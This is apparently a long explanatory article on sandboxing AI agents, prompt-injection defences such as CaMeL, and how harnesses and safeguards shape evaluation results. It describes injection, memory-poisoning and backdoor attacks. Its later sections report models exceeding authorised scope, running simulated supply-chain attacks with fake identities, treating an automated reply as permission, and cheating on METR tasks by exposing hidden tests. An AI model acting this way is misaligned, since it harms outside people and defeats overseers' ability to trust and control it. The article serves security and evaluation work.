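Running hostile code in a sandbox is an easier way to establish whether it can contain such code. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 short Python tests for this. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 try to change files or permissions, eight try to communicate outside the sandbox, and seven attempt something destructive, such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down.

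Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems, runs untrusted code in the gVisor sandbox, blocks nearly all network traffic, limits time and resources, and supplies data as read-only copies. In tests, it stopped all eight kinds of outside contact and all seven destructive operations. On an unprotected research laptop, every attempt at outside contact succeeded, and so did a forced shutdown.

The tests found one thing that needed a fix or at least an explanation, which was that code on Dyff could read environment variables, the named settings a system passes to programs it starts. Some of these contained keys and internal addresses. Dyff's developers then reviewed whether the code needed access to them. With the network blocked, a program couldn't have sent the keys anywhere itself, but it could have printed them in its results.

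Rabin and colleagues avoided doing real damage in their tests. For example, instead of filling the disk, they checked whether the code had permission to write to a folder. They acknowledge that such checks indicate a risk but don't prove what a real attempt would do. All 51 tests are also known in advance, so passing them shows that a sandbox is free of common mistakes but doesn't show that it would stop a capable attacker.

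### Scoring each layer

People use the word "sandbox" for anything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a proposal from March 2026, tries to make the claims comparable by scoring seven layers separately: isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over particular actions, and logs. The strength of each layer runs from 0 to 4:

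- 0 means no protection.
- 1 means that the code can ignore the rule, such as a setting that asks programs to send their traffic through a filter.
- 2 means that separate software enforces it.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it during the session.
- 4 means that the thing to protect isn't there at all, as in a sandbox with no network device.

E2B, a service that runs code in Firecracker, scores 4 for isolation but only 2 for network controls. It scores 1 for credentials because the code can read any keys a developer passes in. According to georgebuilds, the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and unprotected keys, which gives a false sense of security.

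No product scores well on every layer, so georgebuilds suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This assumes that every action passes through the stronger control. If the second product filters only web traffic and the code can open another type of connection, only the first product's controls apply to that connection. The full scoring text, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, adds that a rule enforced inside the sandbox can't be stronger than the isolation around it, because code that escapes is no longer subject to the rule.

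The chief executive of Coder, a software company, praises the scale in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. But he notes that nearly all the scores come from product documentation rather than testing. He also says the scale doesn't cover what happens after containment fails or how quickly an alert reaches a person.

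The scores also measure little of what the rules permit. According to TechRadar, the taxonomy treats data theft as addressed when files, network and credentials each score at least 2. Cowork would probably have passed before Anthropic's fix, because it had a separate file system, enforced an allowlist and kept credentials outside the virtual machine. The attacker's request still went through because the rules allowed it. The scores are useful for finding an overlooked layer, but a buyer would still have to check what the allowlist permits.

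### How much a useful agent can do without

Strict isolation barely limits programs that only calculate, such as the one about Olivia's bagels or those for most of the maths problems used to test program-aided reasoning. A developer can run such code with the network off and a short time limit, and delete everything afterwards. Anthropic does something similar in its chat product, where Claude runs code in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The drawback is that Claude cannot access the files on the user's computer.

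Coding agents lose more functionality when sandboxed. *SideKernel* (2026) reports 23 tests of whether ordinary capabilities still worked in five sandboxes for such agents. Even the two best, SideKernel itself and Docker Sandboxes, passed only 19 each, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers ran the comparison, and some of the products serve other purposes.

A sandbox can also block legitimate work by accident. According to *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (GitLab, 2026), a June 2026 change to GitLab's default configuration made agents use a type of connection that the sandbox's network filter didn't support, and jobs failed to start. Customised set-ups kept working. Failures like this give people a reason to switch protection off.

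The usual alternative to a sandbox is to ask the user before each risky step, but people tire of being asked. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of requests. After Anthropic added a restricted-process sandbox, in which Claude can write to the project folder but has no network access by default, the number of requests fell by 84%. The tighter isolation made the agent more convenient because Claude no longer had to ask about actions confined to the folder. It still has to ask when a task needs a new website or another folder.

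Isolation doesn't help when the harmful action is of a kind the task requires. An agent that tidies Olivia's accounts must be able to change them, and one that pays her bills must be able to send money. A virtual machine with its own kernel would protect the rest of her computer from either agent, but it wouldn't stop a payment to the wrong person, because from outside the sandbox that looks the same as a payment to the right one.

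## Untrusted text, generated code and rules the interpreter enforces

A sandbox that lets an agent send email can't distinguish between sending Olivia's receipts to her accountant and sending them to a stranger. To do that, the system needs a record of who chose the recipient.

### A tip nobody asked for

Suppose Olivia asks for the total of her receipts. The harness puts their text into the model's context, and the model writes:

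```python
total = sum(amounts)
print(total)
```

One café prints a line at the bottom of its receipts asking customers to add a 10% tip. The model may take this as part of its task and write something else:

```python
total = sum(amounts) * 1.10
print(total)
```

Olivia's $412.60 becomes $453.86, even though the program stays inside its sandbox and reads only the receipts. Nobody means any harm here, but prompt injection works the same way. If the agent also has an email tool, a hidden instruction can add a line to the program that emails the receipts to someone else.

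The model receives Olivia's request and the café's text as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of its input and treat those in another part only as data. Developers can filter out suspicious text or train models to resist injected instructions, but Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

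### The same model in two agents

How often attacks succeed depends on both the model and the software around it. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested six models on 25 risky tasks, such as listing sensitive files. The agents ran in Docker containers, and software checked the containers for real changes after each attempt, because an agent can refuse in words and still run the code.

They used two agents. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to a terminal and adds no safety filter. OpenCodeInterpreter scans the code for forbidden operations before running it in a sandbox. To separate the agent's effect from the model's, Ba and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, in both. The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded:

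| Attack | Where the instruction enters | OpenInterpreter | OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | A faked history of the conversation | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Indirect injection | Tool results or code that the agent trusts | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Direct injection | The user's request | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Backdoor | The developer's standing instructions | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| All four | | 63.2% | 60.0% |

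The figures for indirect injection aren't comparable, because the test replaced the code from OpenCodeInterpreter's model with the attacker's, giving the model no chance to refuse, while OpenInterpreter's model had to read the instruction and write the harmful code itself. Excluding this attack, the averages are 61.0% and 55.6%. Most of that gap comes from memory poisoning, and Ba and colleagues attribute the difference there to OpenCodeInterpreter's isolation. But they compared two whole agents, so the difference could also come from how each one passes earlier conversation to the model.

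Changing the model affected the attack success rate more than changing the agent did. In OpenInterpreter, 69.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o and 48.0% against GPT-5-mini, which rejected far more of them.

Ba and colleagues conclude that the agent's architecture and the model's training together determine how secure the agent is. Their GPT-5-mini results support the claim about training, but their other evidence for it is weaker. Three small models trained for OpenCodeInterpreter had overall rates of 49.3% to 52.6% in that agent, well below GPT-3.5-Turbo's 60.0%, which Ba and colleagues take as a sign that the small models had learned the agent's restrictions. However, almost all of the difference comes from the backdoor attack, and Ba and colleagues also suggest that the small models were too weak to follow the backdoor's rule. On the other three attacks, the small models averaged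 65.7% to 69.4% and GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 67.1%.

Scanning for dangerous code can also miss attacks that describe a program step by step in English. Across the six models, these attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for attacks that included the same program as code.

### Writing the program before reading the email

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose Olivia asks an agent to send her receipts to her accountant, whose address is in the last email she received. The program, adapted from an example by Willison, might be:

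```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the accountant's address", email, EmailAddress)
receipts = get_file("receipts.pdf")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=receipts)
```

CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads Olivia's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the program. It never sees the email.
2. A special interpreter runs the program, which uses a restricted version of Python. It stores the email in a variable and tags it with its source and with the people who may read it. These tags are the capabilities in CaMeL's name.
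3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It can't call any tools, and the interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags `address` as derived from `email`, so the address counts as untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that checks the values and their tags. This one might allow the message if Olivia has already approved the address, and otherwise ask her.

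If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete Olivia's files, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting files and the program has no line that deletes them. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. He credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding a gap in it. The email can cause the quarantined model to return a stranger's address, and the program, running as written, then sends the receipts there. The tags and the policy close this gap.

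*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection of the plan. Trusted information alone determines which sequences of actions are possible, though untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill when an email says it is due, a false email can trigger that payment but can't add a different one.

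Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, messaging, banking and travel. The first version of their paper reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. A revised version reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

### Policies, approvals and leaks

Someone has to write and update the policies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that in a company with hundreds of tools, the policies will become inconsistent and hard to audit. A policy can also be too loose. One that allows email to anyone in Olivia's contacts won't stop a message to the wrong contact.

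Asking Olivia whenever the policy is unsure can also lead to approval fatigue, as seen with Claude Code. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Tallam and Miller would ask fewer questions by sorting actions by risk. Reading a calendar would need no approval, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and a payment would need the full check.

The tags show where a value came from, but not whether it is true. If an email overstates what Olivia owes, the quarantined model can accurately extract the false amount. A summary can also pass a hidden instruction on to Olivia, who may then follow it herself.

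The tracking itself can leak. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL can miss information carried by a step that the program skips. Here is a version of their example, in which Ben must not learn anything about Olivia's bank balance:

```python
rich = True
low = True
if balance > 1000:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(recipient="Ben", body="Hello")
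```

If the balance is $5,000, the interpreter sets `low` to False and tags it as private. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` stays True without a private tag. The policy therefore allows the message, and Ben can infer that Olivia has more than $1,000. If the balance is $500, he gets no message.

An attacker would struggle to exploit this, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the attacker's text. But the example shows that the guarantee depends on tracking every way one value can affect another. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small language with a proof, checked in Lean, that covers every program written in it. The proof allows some exceptions, such as information revealed by whether a program finishes.

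### The price in unfinished tasks

Other researchers have found that CaMeL reduces task completion by far more than the 7 points reported in its revised paper. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. It completed 70.1% of them without a defence and 29.9% with an adapted version of CaMeL.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models. With policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with policies off. Much of the protection didn't depend on the policies. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 required an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. In tests of the other combinations, CaMeL without policies still resisted 138 of 141 attacks with one model.

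Stronger models cope better with having to plan before they see any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. It lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the strongest two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests ran without policies. If policies cut completion as sharply as they did in the banking tests, even these two models would complete far fewer tasks under full protection.

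A low rate of successful attacks means little without the task completion rate, because no attack would succeed against an agent that did nothing. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that a simple filter on the agent's tools stopped every attack in AgentDojo's banking tests, but task completion fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. Without any defence, only 4.3% of attacks had succeeded.

### Passing a message to another agent

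CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL, to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a co-worker. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well.

The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages:

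```python
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie: {summary}")
```

The receiving agent treats the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the hidden instruction as a trusted one and wrote a program with a second message, to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In their repaired version, multi-CaMeL, the request and the data travel separately:

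```python
notification_agent(
    "Send the summary to Julie",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The receiving agent's privileged model gets the instruction but not the contents of `summary`. The interpreter enforces this by rejecting any request whose wording depends on a tool's output. The tags stay attached to the data as it passes between agents.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading this as immunity, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in large tests.

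### Checking the plan or the action

A policy that runs just before an action may stop a task after most of the work is done. *CaMeLoT*, a 2026 extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), checks the whole program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a map of every path that a run could take and tests the map against rules such as this one:

AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

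AG means "at every point on every path". The rule requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model uses it to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program. CaMeL still applies its own checks afterwards, because some facts are known only when the program runs.

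Ma and Schmid let the model plan as it goes, but they restrict its actions. When their agent reads an invoice, a trusted gateway stores the original and gives the model a reference number and a short summary with details such as the vendor, amount and due date. The model can propose sending the invoice to someone for approval. If the policy permits this, a separate program checks that the request hasn't changed before sending the invoice, since changing the recipient cancels the permission.

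With GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The model still reads the summaries, so misleading text can influence what it proposes. The policy then has to catch any bad proposal.

*Kairos* (2026), which also enforces its rules outside the model, reports an even smaller drop in task completion, from 87.0% without a defence to 84.6% with it, using the model Qwen3.6-35B. On a set of open-ended tasks, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7% and barely affected completion when there was no attack. But during attacks, the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence. These figures and SecureClaw's come from the systems' own developers.

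### Doing what the file says

CaMeL works least well when the plan depends on the data. An agent that operates a computer by clicking, for example, needs a plan that covers whatever might appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on it without policies, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. The file's contents could then determine which tools ran, so an attacker who had changed the file could trigger any of them without making the program depart from its plan. A policy can prevent this by blocking actions determined by the file's contents, but then the agent can't do what the user asked.

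Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in their own language, lets the model explicitly mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the description. When Randori could not accept untrusted values, it blocked the attack but could no longer pay a genuine bill from a file. The genuine and forged payment details came from the same file, so they had the same tags.

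## Measuring the model, the tools and the whole system

In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, the same model completed about twice as many tasks with CaMeL's policies switched off as with them on. Both figures measure the model together with the software around it. Testers may want to compare models running in the same software, or to find out how well a particular system works in the form people will use, but one test rarely does both.

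### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a separate score for each question. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measures whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes.

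Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the model's context.

These two harnesses differ in memory, not code. If Astra works out on turn 5 that a red tile opens a door, it starts turn 6 in the Standard harness without that information unless it wrote a note, whereas the Adapter keeps its earlier reasoning.

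ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
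| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from rows with different effort levels. At the same effort, Astra scored 36 to 81 points higher in the Adapter harness than in the Standard one. Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Adapter, where Astra had almost no room left to improve. Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, which is hard to explain and is a reason not to rely on any single figure. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

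ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which has a sandbox where the model can run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then separate programs to handle combat and predict where the patrols would move. It used another program to check these predictions against the board. This is program-aided reasoning, and ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so comparing these results with theirs would be unfair.

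Both headline scores are legitimate, but people quickly confused them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. On that basis, 54.9 points of the apparent 92.1-point lead come from the models and 37.2 from the harnesses. The split could differ if the models were compared in the Adapter harness instead. If Sol gained 60 points from the Adapter, for example, Astra's lead in that harness would be only about 32 points.

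A harness that gives enough help can completely hide the differences between models. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, on which the model scores 30.2% without the harness. A company choosing a finished agent may not care how much of the result comes from the model, but someone choosing a model for their own harness needs to know, and the Standard scores are a better guide for them.

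### With and without the interpreter

To find out what a code interpreter contributes, testers can run each model on the same problems with and without it and keep everything else the same. They need to do this for every model they want to compare, as two of the seven models in *From Proof to Program* illustrate:

| | Text only | With code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | +19.3 |
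| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | +0.3 |
| o4-mini's lead | −0.3 | +18.7 | +19.0 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, which is how much the effect of the tool depends on the model:

(64.4 − 45.1) − (45.7 − 45.4) = 19.0 points

If code helped every model equally, the interaction would be zero, and text-only scores alone would predict which model does best with tools. Here the text-only scores were nearly equal, but the scores with code differed by about 19 points. With 1,000 test problems, the interaction has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so it is clearly real. GPT-4.1-mini's loss of 1.3 points with code could easily be due to chance.

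It is less clear where the 19 points come from, because each model used its own developer's interpreter. OpenAI's and Google's interpreters may differ in time limits, libraries or instructions to the model about when to run code. Giving both models the same Python sandbox would remove those differences, but the existing comparison is more useful to a customer choosing between the two products as sold.

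Models with access to a tool don't always use it. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. GPT-5's score rose by 4.4 points with access. If access made no difference on the problems where GPT-5 ran no code, the gain on the problems where it did was about 6 points (4.4 ÷ 0.737).

Stronger models also have less room to gain. Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5 points, nearly three times as many as GPT-5, but it had failed 72.0% of the problems in text, compared with GPT-5's 32.5%. As a share of those failures, the gains are similar, at 17% and 14%. A report that gives only the gain in points makes the interpreter look far more useful to Claude Opus 4 than to GPT-5.

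### More than one tool

Testing each tool by itself can miss most of the improvement the tools produce together. Suppose Olivia's receipts are in several currencies, and an agent must look up exchange rates and add up the amounts. With invented numbers, it might get the right total 20% of the time without tools, 25% with an interpreter, 30% with a search tool and 90% with both. The interpreter alone adds 5 percentage points and the search tool alone adds 10, but together they add 70.

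Testing every combination of *n* tools takes 2ⁿ test conditions, or 32 for an agent with five tools. Testing the full system, then once with each tool removed, takes only six. This reveals any tool the system can't do without, but it misses tools that can replace each other, since removing either one makes no difference while the other remains.

Developers often publish a benchmark score only with tools or only without them, so readers can't tell how much the tools help. OpenAI's table for Astra lists only a score with tools (57.2%) for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and only a score without tools (92.7%) for ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a screen.

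OpenAI also reports that Astra completes the web-browsing tasks in Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as Sol users are used to. OpenAI changed the model and the Codex harness at the same time, so to separate their effects it would have to run Sol in the new harness and Astra in the old one.

### Safeguards shrink the gap between models

For two of its safeguards, OpenAI does publish both conditions. One is a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tell the model when to stop and get the user's approval. The other is Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results for the confirmation policy, and the launch announcement has those for Auto-review. The percentages are the share of tests with a harmful or unauthorised outcome:

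| Safeguard | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| Confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| Confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Confirmation policy | GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Auto-review | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The same calculation gives an interaction of 10.4 points for the confirmation policy, which lowered Sol's rate by 10.8 points and Astra's by 0.4. Sol's rate was 15.4 points higher than Astra's without the policy and 5.0 points higher with it. Auto-review narrowed the gap more, from 19.6 points to 2.5.

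The confirmation policy is on by default, so the right-hand column is closer to what users get. The left-hand column is better evidence about the models themselves, and it matters to developers who build their own agents and may leave the policy out. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary work.

An overall rate can also hide which type of harm a safeguard misses. With the confirmation policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, but Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

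### Which model stays within its limits?

Two tests published in September 2026 ranked Sol and Astra in opposite orders. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra carried out a forbidden attack in 29.2% of runs, while Sol did so in 6.3%.

OpenAI tests whether a model that keeps failing at its own task will attack something outside its assigned target. The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI placed a second flag in the software that runs the test. Getting this flag would also take a real attack, but an easier one.

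AISI's test puts the model in a simulated security exercise where it can reach simulated open-source projects outside its scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in this test Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts arguing against accurate security reviews, and delivered harmful code to the projects. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would reach everyone who installs the software.

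| | OpenAI's test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | Two planted services in the test software | Simulated open-source projects |
| What the figure counts | Substantial attacks on the planted services | Completed supply-chain attacks |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Cyber classifiers off |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

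Cyber classifiers are filters meant to block this kind of activity, so both tests measured the models without a protection that normal users would have.

AISI's figure counts only completed attacks, which depend on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. Suppose, using invented rates of trying, that one model tries in half its runs and succeeds in one of every eight attempts. It completes an attack in 6.3% of runs. A second model that tries in 35% of its runs and succeeds in five of every six attempts completes an attack in 29.2% of runs. The second model would be more dangerous even though it tries less often. Skill can't be the whole explanation for AISI's result, however, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

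The harness probably contributed to AISI's result. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If the harness had answered "no" or waited for a person to reply, AISI might have recorded fewer attacks by Astra and the same number by the other two. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

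The models may also have behaved differently because they noticed that the environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. OpenAI cautions that its own count of zero comes from tests with two planted services in unusually hard problems, and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary. How much a count of zero shows also depends on the number of runs. A model that breaks the rules in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without breaking them.

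OpenAI's figure for Sol isn't fixed either. The launch announcement gives 48%, while the system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort.

These results concern different opportunities for misbehaviour, so they don't contradict each other, and averaging them would be meaningless. In a third measurement, closer to everyday use, OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and counted serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the system card's totals of 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, and adds that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. Astra may well be safer than Sol for ordinary coding, but that doesn't make it safe to leave unsupervised with a network connection and a hacking task.

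The network connection is also part of the set-up. In July, AISI ran a cyber test in which agents could reach the live internet. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions and Sol for some. The 122 runs covered several models, so 10 in 122 isn't the rate for any one of them.

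### Eleven hours or 270

METR (2026), which tests AI models independently of their developers, got three very different results for Sol from the same set of runs. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It gave Sol software tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

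METR then had to decide how to score these attempts. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the tester throws out the three attempts. For Sol, the same choice produced these time horizons:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
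|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Thrown out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

None of these is a sound estimate of what Sol can do, as METR says. Counting cheating as failure underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success gives credit for getting past the scoring software. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which explains the very wide interval. The two higher estimates are also far longer than any task in the set.

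Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places even the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, though below Claude Mythos. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. If so, the cheating rate reflects both the model and the test, as Astra's attacks after the automated reply did.

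### Who gets the credit

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on language models alone, claims that the gains from code tools vindicate neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural and symbolic systems. In Tong and colleagues' tests, which partly support him, code had practically no advantage over prose unless an executor ran it, so the gain came from the symbolic software.

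Arguably, most of the credit belongs to the model. Python can do the arithmetic in a word problem, but it can't turn the problem into a program. The model learned to do that by training on large amounts of text and code, not from hand-written rules. The benefit of the tools also varies greatly between models, as the results for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash show. On school problems, models that reason only in text have caught up with those that use symbolic software.

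The argument over how much Python contributes is partly about which baseline to use. In Gao and colleagues' tests, running the programs in Python scored 6.4 points higher than reasoning in prose, and 48.8 points higher than having the model state the programs' results itself. Python without a model would have solved nothing. Since neither part reaches the combined score alone, there is no way to calculate how much of it belongs to each.

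The dispute is also partly about definitions. If any system that passes work from a neural network to an interpreter is neurosymbolic, then today's leading products are neurosymbolic, and Marcus is right almost by definition. A stricter definition would require the model itself to reason with explicit symbols and rules, and a higher score with Python is not evidence that it does.

Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 fall between the two definitions. In the games, Astra invented a shorthand for objects, controls and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. Astra followed the shorthand itself and no interpreter ran it, although it looks like a small programming language. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% isn't evidence for symbolic software either, because it came from better memory.

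Marcus's claim holds for exact computation, where models with an executor have clearly done better than the same models without one. The results don't show whether more training could let a neural network work without the executor, or whether the next large gains will come from symbolic tools, memory or training.

### What a report has to state

Someone reading a test result should be able to repeat the test, or at least judge whether the tested system resembles the one they plan to use. To do that, they need to know the model version, tools, permissions, budget, number of attempts, cost and safeguards.

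The reasoning effort should be reported as part of the model version. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum.

The two scores didn't cover the same tasks, either. Astra's covered all 122, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. If Fable averaged 60% on the 113, its score on all 122 would be between 55.6% (with zero on the other nine) and 63.0% (with full marks on them), a range wider than Astra's lead.

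A budget can limit tokens, time, money or turns, and a tight limit can lower a model's score. In OpenAI's published table, Sol scored 5.5% on a set of recent flaws in the Chrome browser. OpenAI attributes the low score to a limit of 300 turns in a footnote, and reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

The number of attempts matters just as much. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The second figure is relevant if someone can recognise the right answer among the four. For a task that has to work every time, a stricter measure is better, such as the share of questions a model gets right in all five attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 62.5% on this measure in AA-AnalystAgent, a test with spreadsheets and reports.

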